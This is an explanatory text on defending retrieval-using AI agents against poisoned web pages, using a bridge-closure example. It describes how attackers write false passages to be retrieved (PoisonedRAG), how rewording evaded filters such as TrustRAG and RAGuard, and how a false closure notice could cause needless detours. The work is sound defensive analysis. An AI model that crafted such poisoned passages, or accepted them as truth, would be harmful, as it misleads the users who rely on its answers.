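A planted false statement is harder to recognise than a planted instruction, because it can look like any other sentence. Suppose the haulage agent needs to know whether a bridge is still open to heavy lorries. It retrieves five web pages, of which three list the bridge as closed and two list it as open. The agent cannot inspect the bridge, and each page is plausible by itself. But it can treat each source as a component with an unknown error rate, and use the sources to check one another.

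### False documents written to be retrieved

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) was the first demonstration of this attack on retrieval systems. The attacker chooses a question and a false answer, then writes a text. The text must resemble the question closely enough for the search to return it, and a language model that reads only that text must give the false answer. The researchers added five such texts per question to a database of 2.7 million. On one standard set of questions, the model then gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time.

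An attacker can often find a place to publish easily. Anyone can put up a website, and Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. The attack may also need fewer than five texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) allows only one text per question and still reports effective attacks on several sets of questions.

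Systems without a defence remain vulnerable. *Divide and Doubt* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) repeated the original attack on three open models, and it succeeded about 90% of the time. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) cites a benchmark of 13 attacks, which worked less well on expanded collections of documents, probably because more honest pages then compete for the few places in the model's input.

### Answering from each passage separately

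If the model reads all five pages together, one poisoned page can change how it interprets the rest, for example by claiming that the closure notices are out of date. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called RobustRAG that prevents this. The model answers the question from each passage separately, or replies "I don't know", so a poisoned passage can change only its own answer. Software then combines the answers.

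When the possible answers are fixed in advance, the software can take a majority vote. Suppose the attacker has poisoned at most two of the five pages. If the three honest pages all give "closed", the attacker can produce at most two votes for "open", so "closed" wins whatever the poisoned pages contain. In general, the vote is safe if the honest pages' top answer leads its nearest rival among those pages by more than the number of poisoned pages.

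If at most two pages are poisoned, any answer with votes from three pages has the support of at least one unpoisoned page, even though the agent does not know which pages are poisoned.

The guarantee covers only the first of these cases:

| The five pages | Votes for "closed" (true) | Votes for "open" (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Three honest, two poisoned | 3 | 2 |
| Two honest, three poisoned | 2 | 3 |
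| Three honest but one lacks the answer, two poisoned | 2 | 2 |
| Three honest but two lack the answer, two poisoned | 1 | 2 |
| Three honest but the answer needs two of them together, two poisoned | 0 | 2 |

A simple vote among retrieved documents fails when most of them are poisoned, just as a vote among sensors fails when most are compromised. Honest pages also have to be relevant. If an agent needs to know whether a bridge is closed, an honest page about the bridge's history doesn't help unless it mentions the closure, so the useful honest pages must outnumber the poisoned ones. Xiang and colleagues point out that otherwise even a person could not answer reliably from the passages alone.

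The last case arises when the agent asks whether a particular lorry may cross the bridge, and one page gives the lorry's weight while another gives the bridge's limit. Neither page answers the question alone. Xiang and colleagues designed RobustRAG for questions that one passage can answer, and they suggest splitting harder questions into simpler ones. The software can also give the model passages in small groups, but then one poisoned passage can spoil its whole group. If five pages are split into three groups of at most two, two poisoned pages could spoil two of the three groups.

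Free-text answers are harder to count, because "no heavy lorries" and "closed above 20 tons" may mean the same thing. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. It drops the rare keywords, and the model writes a final answer from the rest.

Certified accuracy is the worst case, the share of questions that the system will answer correctly no matter what the attacker writes. With one poisoned passage in ten and the model Mistral-7B, it was 71% for multiple-choice questions, compared with ordinary accuracy of 81% without an attack. For short written answers, it was 38%, compared with 71% without an attack. Against two actual attacks on the short-answer questions, the system still got 72% right, and the attacks' success rate fell from 66% and 80% to 15%. Certified accuracy fell to zero when half the passages were poisoned. Each test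 used only 100 questions, so small differences mean little.

### Finding the largest group that agrees

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also has the model answer from each passage separately, but uses these answers only to select passages. A smaller model compares the answers in pairs and marks the contradictions. Software then finds the largest set of passages with no contradictions between them, and the main model reads that set together. If two sets are equally large, the software chooses the one with the higher-ranked search results. In the two-against-two case above, it would choose correctly if the top-ranked page reported the closure.

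If the comparisons are always right and fewer than half of the passages are poisoned, the chosen set contains exactly the honest passages. When the comparisons can be wrong, the proof applies only if there are many passages and at most a fifth of them are poisoned.

The table shows the share of questions GPT-4o-mini answered correctly when given ten passages, one of which contained a planted instruction. The paper reports similar trends for false statements.

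| Method | No attack | Attack in the top-ranked passage | Attack in the lowest-ranked passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| RobustRAG | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |

The two teams disagree about whether to trust search rank. Shen and colleagues argue that a high rank is hard to fake because engineers have spent two decades making search engines resistant to manipulation. Xiang and colleagues decline to rely on rank because attackers can influence it. Each position seems reasonable for a different kind of system. A large search engine weighs many signals, but a firm's own document store may rank pages only by similarity to the question, and attackers write poisoned texts to match the question closely.

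Chen and colleagues tested these defences under much worse conditions, in which poisoned passages could fill all five places. The original attack succeeded 68% of the time against RobustRAG and 93% against ReliabilityRAG, slightly more than with no defence. These results do not contradict either guarantee, because neither covers a poisoned majority, but an agent should not rely on either one if a single attacker could fill most of its search results.

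TrustRAG, a filter that looks for clusters of suspiciously similar passages, did far better against the original attack, which succeeded only 2% of the time. But when Chen and colleagues varied the passages' style and wording, the success rate rose to 29%. Against another filter, RAGuard, it rose from 6% to 64%. The attack received no feedback from the defences, so an attacker who could see their responses and adjust the passages might succeed even more often.

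*GuardRAG* (2026), which also removes suspicious clusters, acknowledges that a few poisoned passages may leave too weak a pattern to detect, and that honest passages in close agreement can look like a coordinated attack. Close agreement can be evidence of truth, as voting assumes, or of tampering, as these filters assume, depending on whether the sources reached their answers independently.

### Weighing sources by their reliability

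A plain vote gives a careless website as much influence as the county's road department. If the agent knows how often each source is right, it can do better. Suppose the sources make independent errors, and "open" and "closed" are equally likely before the agent reads anything. Let *r* be the probability that a source is right about a yes-or-no claim. Each source that reports "closed" multiplies the odds of "closed" by *r*/(1 − *r*), and each that reports "open" divides them by its own *r*/(1 − *r*). With logarithms, the agent can add and subtract instead:

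weight of a source = ln(*r* / (1 − *r*))

If the road department is right 90% of the time, its weight is 2.20. Two drivers' forums, each right 60% of the time, have a weight of 0.41 each, or 0.81 together. If the department reports "closed" and both forums report "open", the odds are 4 to 1 that the bridge is closed, although a simple majority vote would give "open". A source that is right half the time has zero weight, and one that is usually wrong has a negative weight, so its report counts as evidence for the opposite.

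The agent seldom knows these reliabilities in advance, but it can estimate them and the facts together. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate clinicians' error rates from their records without knowing the patients' true condition. In a simple version of the method, the agent takes many questions that several sources answer and then:

1. **Guesses the facts** by majority vote.
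2. **Scores the sources** by how often each one agrees with those guesses.
3. **Reweights the votes** using the scores, which may change some of the guesses.
4. **Repeats** the last two steps until the answers settle.

Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google (2015) applied the same idea to the web in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, using 2.8 billion automatically extracted facts to estimate the trustworthiness of 119 million pages. Their model separates a page's own errors from those of the software that extracted the facts. An agent needs to make the same distinction, because if its language model misreads "closed until 5 May" as "closed from 5 May", the agent could wrongly lower its trust in the road department.

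The method cannot work from agreement alone. For yes-or-no claims, sources that are right 90% of the time produce the same pattern of agreement as sources that are wrong 90% of the time. The agent must assume that most sources are better than chance, or include some questions whose answers it knows, such as ones about the state of bridges that the firm's own drivers crossed that day.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) uses this loop in a system called RA-RAG. The system estimates each source's reliability from a set of test questions. For a new question, it consults the four most reliable sources that have an answer and takes a weighted vote. In one example, two sources with estimated reliabilities of 26% and 32% dated a television series' return to November 2018, while a third, estimated at 89%, dated it to November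 2017, so RA-RAG correctly chose 2017.

The estimates were also fairly close for real sources. Fact-checkers had found 16.5% of one politician's claims true, and RA-RAG estimated 17.5%. For an account that posts breaking news on X, the figures were 73.8% and 66.0%.

In a harsher test with nine sources, between one and seven were adversaries that gave false information 90% of the time. Plain voting deteriorated sharply once there were more than four adversaries. RA-RAG held up much better even when adversaries were the majority, presumably because their false answers often differed from one another. If seven sources all gave the same false answers, they would win the first vote and get the highest scores.

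These adversaries also did not try to earn trust before lying, as a patient attacker would. Hwang and colleagues warn of a similar case in which someone takes over a reliable source's account. They add that specialised topics may have too few sources to cross-check.

*Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (2025) scores each source only on claims drawn from the other sources' documents, so a site cannot raise its score just by filling its page with easy, true statements.

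### When pages copy one another

Adding the weights is correct only if the sources are independent. Six independent sites that are each right 60% of the time have a combined weight of 2.43, slightly more than the road department's 2.20. If all six sites carry copies of one article, they should count once, with a weight of 0.41. The probability that the bridge is closed is then 86%, but an agent that counted every copy would put it at 44%.

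Copies also distort the estimates of reliability. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, give an example in which five sources list the employers of five researchers. Only the first source is right about all five. The fourth and fifth copy from the third, and the fifth adds a mistake. A plain vote gets three of the five employers wrong, and scoring the sources against that vote gives almost the reverse of their true accuracy:

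| Source | Correct answers | Agreement with the first vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 2 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 3 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 4, copied from 3 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 5, copied from 3 with a mistake | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

Reweighting the votes with these scores would make the errors harder to remove, so the agent needs to start looking for copying in the first round.

Shared errors are the best clue that one source copied another. Accurate sources agree on correct answers whether or not they copy, but there are many ways to be wrong, so two independent sources seldom make the same mistake. Suppose two sites are each right 60% of the time, and every question has five equally likely wrong answers. If the sites work independently, they will give the same wrong answer to a question 0.4 × 0.4 / 5 = 3.2% of the time. If one copies 80% of its answers from the other, they will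 do so about 33% of the time. Each shared error multiplies the odds of copying by about 10, while each shared correct answer multiplies them by only 1.5. Three shared errors multiply the odds by about a thousand.

Finding copiers and finding wrong answers depend on each other, so Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava add copy detection to the loop and count only the part of each vote that is probably independent. They tested the method on author lists for computer-science books from 877 online bookstores, and checked 100 of the books against their covers. Plain voting got 71% right. Allowing for the stores' accuracy raised this to 79%, allowing for copying to 83%, and allowing for both to 87%. Popularity was a poor guide, since a vote among only the ten most-copied stores got 58% right.

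*Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) suggests another way to detect copying, which is to compare a source's accuracy on the material it shares with another source to its accuracy on the rest. A large difference is a sign that the source copied the shared material. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) describes methods that also use how sources update their data. If one site always changes an hour after another, it is probably a copy. The survey also notes that sources may copy through a chain, or all copy from a source the agent never retrieved.

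A careful attacker can leave very little of this evidence. If six new sites use different wording and share only one false claim, that claim may not be enough to link them. Honest sources can also share an error because it is a common misconception, so an agent that treats every shared error as copying will discard some independent evidence.

### Who published a page, and when

A page's provenance, meaning where it came from and how it has changed, can help an agent judge it when its contents do not. If six articles about a bridge all cite one notice from the road department, the agent should find that notice and count it once. Dates can also resolve an apparent contradiction, since a page from last month that describes the bridge as open may have been correct then.

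A recent edit to a page deserves some caution because other readers have had little time to correct it. For a fact that rarely changes, such as a bridge's height, the agent can compare the page with an older version. This does not work for a fact that has just changed. If the bridge closed this morning, the newest edit may be the only correct one.

Xiang and colleagues treat timestamps as unreliable because a website can put any date it likes on its pages. The agent should prefer records that the publisher does not control, such as a copy in a public archive or the agent's own log of earlier visits. Even when the publisher's name is correct, someone else may have written the passage, such as a reader leaving a comment.

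Language models make little use of such information on their own, as the tests with reliability labels on search results suggested. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in about 670,000 trials. Each model estimated a number, learned that a named news site had given a different figure, and then estimated again. The models changed their answer more for the more reliable of two sites only 51% to 52% of the time, barely better than chance. A site's popularity had slightly more influence than its reliability.

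Larger and newer models, up to GPT-5, the newest tested, were no better at this. Asking a model to rate the source before answering again slightly raised the correlation between a site's reliability and how much the model changed its answer, from about 0.03 to 0.09, where 1 would be perfect. The models' own ratings matched expert ratings moderately well, with a correlation of 0.41, so part of the problem is that the models don't apply these ratings when they answer. Having the model rate each source and ordinary software calculate the weights may work better.

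### When the minority is right

Suppose the road department closes the bridge at 8 a.m. and posts a notice, while four other sites still list it as open. A majority vote would reject the notice, and ReliabilityRAG would remove it before the main model wrote its answer, so the user might never learn of the closure. New information often appears in one source first, so a defence that always follows the majority will be slow to let it through.

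Reliability weights protect the notice only if the department already has a good record. If the four sites are independent and each is right 60% of the time, their combined weight is 1.62, less than the department's 2.20. If the notice came from an unknown local engineer with a weight of 0.41, the sites would outweigh it, and the probability that the bridge is closed would be about 23%.

The agent can still act on that 23%, because sending the lorry to a closed bridge may be far worse than taking a detour. If the agent keeps only the winning answer, "open", it loses the information it needs for this decision.

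An attacker could exploit this caution with one false closure notice, sending the firm's lorries on needless detours. The damage is limited to the cost of the detours, and the firm can check afterwards whether the bridge was open and, if it was, give the source of the notice less weight.
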